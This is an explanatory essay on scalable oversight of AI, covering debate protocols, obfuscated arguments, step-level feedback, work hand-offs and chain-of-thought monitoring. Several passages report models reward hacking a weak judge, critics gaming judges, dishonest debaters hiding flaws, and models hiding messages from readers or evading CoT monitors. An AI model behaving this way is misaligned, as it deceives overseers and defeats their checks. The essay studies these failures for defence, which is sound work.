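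Suppose the debater chose the 100 ranges so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. Each claim then has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If a judge picked one claim at random and could settle it for certain, the judge would expose the lie 1 per cent of the time.

A hundred workers could instead each examine one claim at the same time. Each would reasonably report that their claim is 99 per cent likely to be true. Voting can remove accidental mistakes from a long chain of steps, but it would make things worse here because the voters would approve all 100 claims.

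The workers' reports don't determine whether the conclusion holds:

| How the 100 claims are related | Chance that each is true | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| All true together or all false together | 99% | 99% |
| Independent of one another | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one is false | 99% | 0% |

A worker who sees only one claim can't tell which row applies. The failure therefore comes from how the reports are recombined, not from working in parallel. No worker had to wait for another, so examining the claims one after another would have produced the same 100 reports.

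Checking every claim conclusively would find the flaw, but each range contains more than 10³⁰⁰ numbers, too many to check. Halving the disagreement, as in a dispute over repeated squaring, doesn't help because the honest debater has to know which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to establish an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many of its parts are wrong. Barnes added in the discussion that amplification has the same weakness. A tree of workers can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and a supervisor may be unable to tell this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

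### An opponent who only has to be unsure

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, says how likely things are to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the procedure roughly as follows:

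1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each subclaim, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until a person can judge the claim directly.

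At the end, Alice gains the size of Bob's error from Bob if she named the right direction and loses the same amount to him if she named the wrong one. If Bob said 70 per cent and the claim is true, that amount is 0.3. A similar transfer of points after each split tests whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support.

Suppose a person could somehow judge each of the 100 claims about RSA-2048. Bob says that Alice's conclusion is false, that exactly one of her claims is false, and that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. Alice picks a claim and says that 99 per cent is too low. She gains 0.01 the 99 times in 100 that she is right and loses 0.99 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 99 per cent is too high.

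Bob must also account for how the claims depend on each other. If he treated them as independent, his estimates would imply a 37 per cent chance that RSA-2048 is prime. Alice could exploit the mismatch between that figure and his earlier answer that it isn't prime.

This defence works only if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is. If she did, she could pick the false claim, say that 99 per cent was too high, and gain 0.99. When a reader raised this case, Irving replied that the method needs some version of "B knows what A knows". Developers might meet this condition by using copies of one model and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning, but it would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

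### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob can also use small doubts dishonestly. Suppose all 100 of Alice's claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. Whichever claim Alice picks, his estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains 0.01 for exposing his completely wrong conclusion.

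To rule this out, Alice needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable ("rho-stable") if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability can produce at most a ρε chance of a wrong conclusion. A smaller ρ therefore means that the same errors put the conclusion at less risk.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if each estimate is off by at most 1 point |
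|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims must be true | 100 | 100% |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and 50 do | 50 | 50% |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and 66 do | about 4 | about 4% |

Even if Bob spreads his doubts evenly across the 66 supporting papers, he has to be wrong by about 26 percentage points on each one to overturn the majority, and Alice can easily expose an error that large. The available reward also grows by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob than she lost in earlier rounds.

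If an argument is stable and Alice can answer every part of it correctly, she earns at least a fixed positive reward on average by being honest, however Bob plays. Without stability, she has no such guarantee and may lose even though she is right. Even then, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining more than a negligible amount, on average, from wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe.

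The main theorem in the June 2025 version contained an error. It defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the ones before it. In July 2026, three new co-authors corrected the theorem by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### What the guarantee costs

If each claim splits into q parts and the splitting goes d levels deep, the full argument has qᵈ end points. Prover-estimator debate needs roughly ρᵈ debates to give a useful training signal. With 99 parts, five levels and ρ = 4, the argument has 9.5 billion end points but needs only about 1,000 debates.

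The saving disappears when an argument needs every step. Splitting a transcript into halves gives q = 2, but ρ is also 2 because both halves must be right. A transcript of about a million steps has 20 levels, so the method needs about one debate per step. Doubly-efficient debate avoids needing this many debates when Bob can redo the computation himself and point to the faulty step.

Bob's computation is a greater obstacle. The proof represents his probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the theorem is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. The proof also shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one uses the correct answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope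 that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues' protocol removes both limits. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. He doesn't have to judge whether any of them is true. If Alice's answer is wrong, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it. For ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), this is 1 in 64, so 200 debates would expose the error about 96 per cent of the time.

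Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human judgements and not to how people reach them. Better methods may exist for judgements with a known structure, such as those in arithmetic. For other judgements, new debate rules won't solve the problem of arguments that one hidden error can overturn.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that sturdy arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But evidence can look more independent than it is. Ten newspaper articles that all rely on one press release provide little more support than one article, and a judge who sees each article separately may not notice the shared source.

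In response to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it did not solve the original examples and that it excluded proofs and other arguments in which every step must be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they take as much work as checking everything. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in 2020 might have used poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that only experiments could show how often the problem arises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program such as Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and debate for the less precise ones.

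### True statements that mislead

An argument can also mislead by omission, as some did in Ought's experiment with film reviews. Suppose a report says that a bridge's deck has no cracks, its railings are firm and its lights work, and concludes that the bridge is safe. All three statements are true, but the report leaves out that the inspectors found broken cables.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem too. Their rules required the honest debater to choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute, which didn't help when all the claims were correct. So they added the option for either debater to argue about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater could then bring up the cables. This works if the honest debater knows about them and can convince the judge that they matter.

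The mathematical guarantees still depend on someone noticing when a subclaim is missing. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the subclaims, and that the rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaims are judged correctly. "The bridge is safe if the deck, railings and lights are sound" doesn't meet this assumption, because a bridge can pass all three checks and still be unsafe. Someone has to reject the rule before the debate relies on it, and a worker asked only about the railings can't do that.

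AI judges are poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes, some of which left out information. Under the original instructions, which said that omissions were not errors, the judge flagged 16.4 per cent of the incomplete notes. It flagged 13.1 per cent when that line was deleted and 25.6 per cent when it was told to report omissions. Under each set of instructions, it also flagged about 12 per cent of the notes that had nothing wrong with them. So unless it was told to look for omissions, the judge was hardly more likely to flag an incomplete note than a good one.

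AI judges can miss misleading omissions even when they have a verdict for them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges could mark a claim as "conflicting" if it was accurate but left out context that would change the impression it gave. They used this verdict less often than they should have.

Evidence is easier to omit when only one side presents it. In this arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with people, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

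### Trials with people and models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with the full prover-estimator procedure. They trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final subclaims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch.

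Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable through ordinary training, and that the small size of the models doesn't fully explain the failure. But their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the procedure would fail anyway if the models couldn't split a question sensibly. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment barely tested whether the method resists obfuscated arguments.

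Larger experiments have tested simpler debates, in which the judge sees the whole exchange and nobody follows a chain of subclaims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers.

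In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. *Research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports a similar problem in another experiment on mathematics. Critics learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving. Such a critic would be a poor defence against obfuscation, because it objects whether or not a flaw exists.

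People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total on little-known scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50 per cent. Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

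*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This may explain some of the mixed results, but an average improvement is weak evidence that judges can detect hidden flaws. A judge who is right 58 per cent of the time falls far short of the 99 per cent confidence that the physics debates often required.

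Barnes has therefore called for experiments in which well-trained judges study each case closely and success means very reliable answers, not just better answers than some alternative method gives. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, has suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could then present a proof that is correct in every step but isn't the one in the textbook.

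## How should oversight handle tasks that stay serial?

Suppose a task is a chain of 1,000 steps, each step takes a worker 15 minutes, and no step can start until the previous one ends. The task takes 250 hours, however many workers there are. If the workers record every step in writing, 1,000 checkers can examine one step each in 15 minutes. Combining their verdicts in groups of ten takes three more rounds of 15 minutes, as 1,000 verdicts become 100, then ten, then one, so the whole check takes an hour.

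If somebody checks each step as soon as the worker finishes it, the last check ends 15 minutes after the work does. But if each step has to wait for approval of the one before, the task takes 500 hours.

Waiting for approval matters more when the worker is fast. An AI system that needs ten seconds per step would finish the 1,000-step chain in under three hours, or in about 253 hours if a person spent 15 minutes approving each step. One compromise is to stop after every 100 steps, have 100 people check one step each at the same time, and continue unless somebody objects. The ten stops add two and a half hours, and a mistake that the checkers catch has spoiled at most 100 steps.

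The delay is therefore manageable if people can check the steps separately. There are several ways to organise this, and developers can combine them.

| Design | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One long-running worker and many parallel checkers | A record of everything that affected the result | The worker relied on something that isn't in the record |
| A chain of workers with written hand-offs | A state small enough to pass on | Notes lose a detail or carry a mistake forward |
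| Feedback on every step during training | Reliable judgements of single steps | The model learns to please the judge |
| Steps that a program checks | A formal language for the task | The formal statement isn't the one people wanted |
| Experts who each judge their own part | Questions that divide along the lines of expertise | The fault lies between two fields |

### Handing over unfinished work

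Everything a standard transformer carries from one token to the next can be recomputed from the text, so a fresh copy with the same text can continue from the same place. One long run of such a model is therefore equivalent to a series of copies, each continuing from the text the previous one left. By contrast, a lawyer who works on a case for 250 hours forms hunches that never reach the file, so a successor or a checker sees only part of the work.

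However, the notes get longer, and models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by keeping the hand-offs tiny. Twenty discs on three pegs have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so 32 bits are enough to record the position. Players in Ought's relay, by contrast, sometimes inherited ten pages. In most tasks, somebody has to decide what the next worker needs to know, and that worker may not notice if something is missing.

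A short hand-off between steps doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. At one second per move, the million moves would take 12 days, even if all the votes on each move were cast at once. One confusing move needed 18 rounds of voting, and in a serial task every later step has to wait for a step like that to finish.

### Feedback on every step

Developers can also use step-by-step checks to train a model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school math problems. Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of right answers. But among solutions with the right final answer, the best model trained directly on final answers made reasoning mistakes in 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best model trained on steps.

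The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent figure would fall to 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find an error and rise to 22.8 per cent if only one had to.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and 800,000 human judgements of single steps. A reward model, trained on these judgements to score solutions, picked the best of many attempts at each problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. The two had different training data, but a smaller comparison with matched data also favoured step feedback. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether that model would learn to exploit the reward model.

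They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right. If they had instead added up marks for each step, a 100-step proof with one fatal error would have scored 99 per cent.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a 2026 study of AI agents that analyse data, extends step feedback beyond mathematics. A model trained with step rewards reached 78.7 per cent on one benchmark and beat a model trained only on outcomes, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps.

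*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why final results may not be enough. If each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, the final result provides exponentially less information about steps further back. In Emadi's example of a semiconductor factory, 10,000 tests of finished wafers are enough to judge only about the last 47 stages. By the same formula, doubling the number of tests would add about four stages, and a chain of 1,000 steps would need about 21 evenly spaced checkpoints.

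This model suits work in which later steps can hide or repair earlier mistakes. It suits repeated squaring less well, since almost any mistake there makes the final number wrong, though a wrong number doesn't show where the mistake was.

### Who judges the steps?

People can't label every step that a model writes in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work the central challenge for this kind of reward model. One approach builds on a surprising result from the 2022 experiment, in which reward models that Uesato and colleagues had trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly has a judge assess both the steps and the whole solution,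 but rewards it only for its verdict on the whole. This should work when checking the steps is the easiest way to predict the result. If the judge can predict the result from something else, such as a confident style, its step labels may be unreliable.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI judges on 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems. Labelling the steps reliably took people more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. One leading reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on this one. GPT-5 did much better, averaging about 87 per cent accuracy across right and wrong steps.

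Checking a long chain step by step requires a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of good steps would still raise about ten false alarms in a flawless chain of 1,000 steps. A more lenient judge would raise fewer, but would also miss more real errors.

A model in training may also learn what its judge misses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step judges can be biased, poorly calibrated and vulnerable to gaming. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) left open whether skill at judging mathematical steps carries over to fields such as medicine and law.

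### Giving each checker the right piece

A judge that reads a whole proof can be misled by a plausible argument. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an AI agent write out the missing detail of each step and name every outside result it relied on. The test used 21 research-level proofs, ten of them flawed. Whole-proof judging caught eight of the flawed proofs, while the stepwise method rejected all ten.

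The stepwise method also failed to verify three valid proofs. One proof didn't state that a certain kind of group can be written as matrices, which specialists take for granted, and the agent refused to assume it. Ought's isolated judges had the same problem with film reviews.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewriting a proof before checking it. An AI model divides the proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. Separate calls to the model then check whether each conclusion follows, assuming the earlier modules are correct.

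In one example, an early module proves that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module treats this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The checker found the gap by comparing the two statements, without reading the rest of the proof.

One run of this method found 66 per cent of the errors in 16 proofs that mathematicians had refereed, while a judge that read the whole proof found 54 per cent. About three-quarters of the objections each raised were justified. The method was less reliable on published research papers, where eight runs still missed about 40 per cent of the known errors.

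Splitting the solution into smaller pieces doesn't by itself explain the improvement. On competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues also tried judging each original step separately, with and without the full solution for context. Both versions did worse than judging the rewritten modules. This suggests that overseers should work on where to cut the record and what to state at each cut before adding more checkers.

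### Steps that a program can check

Proofs in a language such as Lean can be checked without a judge who could be persuaded. Barkallah and colleagues attribute this to every step having one precise meaning and every part stating exactly what it assumes and concludes. In May 2026 they wrote that translating modern research into such a language could take experts months or years. By November, Anthropic's agents needed little more than a day for Fermat's Last Theorem, so the time required is becoming a weaker reason to avoid formal proof.

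Programs can check some steps outside mathematics too. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation comes with a contract based on the types of data it accepts and returns. A program checks the contract, so nobody has to label the steps. If a step is meant to find when a patient fell ill, this check can confirm that it returned a date but not that the date is correct, so a person may still need to verify it.

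### Experts who judge only their own part

Sometimes nobody can follow the whole record, but several people each understand part of the subject. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider multiple-choice questions where each option falls within a different specialist's field. For each question, one randomly chosen specialist says whether the option in their field is right. A cardiologist might say only that the illness is not a heart condition.

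These partial answers are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is. Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70 per cent of the time. It is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a third of its wrong answers fall on the option that the specialist ruled out. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option on 90 per cent of such questions. With K options, an evaluator who observes that share, q, can work backwards:

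accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In this example, the result is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The evaluator has to ask more questions, because it needs about 3.9 times as many partial answers as full answers for the same precision. With 16 options and a system that is right 20 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs 71 times as many.

The specialists don't depend on one another, so they can all work at once, however long the AI system's chain of reasoning was. They produce a score for the system over many questions, but they don't establish whether its answer to a particular question is right unless that question happens to go to the specialist for the correct option or for the option the system chose.

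Yin and colleagues also used these scores to choose between designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But they simulated the specialists from known answers. Real specialists make mistakes, and real cases can cross the boundaries between specialties. For example, a heart specialist and a kidney specialist might each approve one of two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together.

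### Can distillation remove the wait?

Distillation probably can't remove the wait when a task stays serial. This is an inference from the depth limits of transformers, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a model has 96 layers, and each level of a tree adds serial work that takes 12 layers and can't be shortened. Eight levels would then take all 96 layers. To imitate a ninth level exactly, the model would need more layers or would have to write out some of its steps.

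A language model that can't do enough serial computation for a task has to approximate. Liu and colleagues suggest that models in this position fall back on shallow rules of thumb, which are fast but unreliable on unfamiliar cases. In amplification, the next round would build on those answers, and the errors could accumulate. Developers might first see this as a gradual loss of accuracy with no obvious cause. They could test for it by letting the model write out its reasoning. A large improvement would suggest that the model had lacked serial computation, although writing can also help in other ways.

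A distilled model that writes out its steps still saves a lot of work, but it must go through them one after another. It would also learn more directly from the path through the tree of subtasks than from the final answers alone, which Christiano and colleagues used.

Distillation can also pass on abilities that the smaller model wouldn't have developed alone. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can reason at length without writing it down and learns to hide messages in its text. A shallower model might then learn to do the same by imitating it. They recommend that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of such models.

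### Reasoning that has to be written down

Serial tasks also have an advantage for oversight. If a model can't do a long chain of reasoning in one pass, it has to write some of it down, and a supervisor can read what it writes.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much a model can do without writing. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable step and the next. They count simple operations on at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers contributes log₂ n to the depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper limit of 11,662 operations, which rises by only 20 when the text doubles in length.

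The limit depends heavily on the type of model:

| Type of model | What the limit on unwritten reasoning depends on |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Mainly the number of layers |
| Recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token | The number of layers plus the length of the text |
| Transformer that passes on internal states in place of written reasoning | The number of layers times the number of such states |
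| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

If Gemma 3 27B passed on 1,000 internal states without writing any words, its limit would rise to about 11.7 million.

Even a standard transformer can do many serial operations between one token and the next. For a task with a chain of ten million operations, Gemma 3 27B would have to write at least 858 tokens, which is little more than a page. This figure assumes the model does as much serial computation per token as its architecture allows, and a trained model may do much less.

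The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's output as readable only if the model first learned it from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must also not have added new symbols without a human meaning or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal states. Under this rule, developers can work out the depth before training begins.

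The depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that reason in internal states could change this quickly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them. It concludes that this model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but later models of this kind might not.

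A model that has to write out its reasoning may still produce text that a supervisor can't use. Sheffield and colleagues' measure stays the same even if further training makes the text illegible. The evidence on whether models can hide what they are doing from a reader is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to do this when they needed written reasoning to succeed. They add that hidden codes are possible in theory, and that a model would probably learn one if developers trained it to. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that needing to write is not a sufficient safeguard.

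The depth argument also applies only to reasoning that takes many steps. An agent might need pages of calculation to analyse a drug trial, but it could decide to leave out an inconvenient result with very little reasoning and without writing any of it down. A long record is therefore better evidence of how a model did the work than of why it chose to do it that way.

### Four questions about a task

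Before choosing a design, an overseer can ask four questions:

1. **How long is the longest chain of dependent steps?** Multiplying its length by the time per step gives the shortest possible wait. If the chain comes from the method, a different method may shorten it.
2. **How much does each step have to pass to the next?** A short, complete state allows fresh workers to take over. If nobody can write the state down, a long-running worker may do better, but the record will have gaps.
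3. **Can somebody judge a step without the rest?** If so, many checkers can work at once. A program is the best checker where the task has a formal language.
4. **If every part is sound, is the whole sound?** If not, somebody also has to judge how the parts fit together and what is missing.

The answers can differ greatly between tasks that all take a long time:

| | Repeated squaring | Formalising a known proof | Planning a transit system |
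|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain | One step per squaring | Shorter once the intermediate statements are fixed | Years, because each new line changes where people live and work |
| What each step passes on | One number | Exact definitions and statements | Maps, budgets and judgements that nobody wrote down |
| Can people check steps separately? | Yes, by redoing them | Yes, with a proof checker | Some of them, such as a passenger estimate for one route |
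| Do sound parts make a sound whole? | Yes | Yes, if the final statement is the intended one | No, since two good routes may compete for the same passengers |

More checkers would help with the first two tasks. For the transit system, a city could also build one line, see how people use it, and decide on the next. That adds to the wait, but it gives planners evidence they could not get by checking the original plan.
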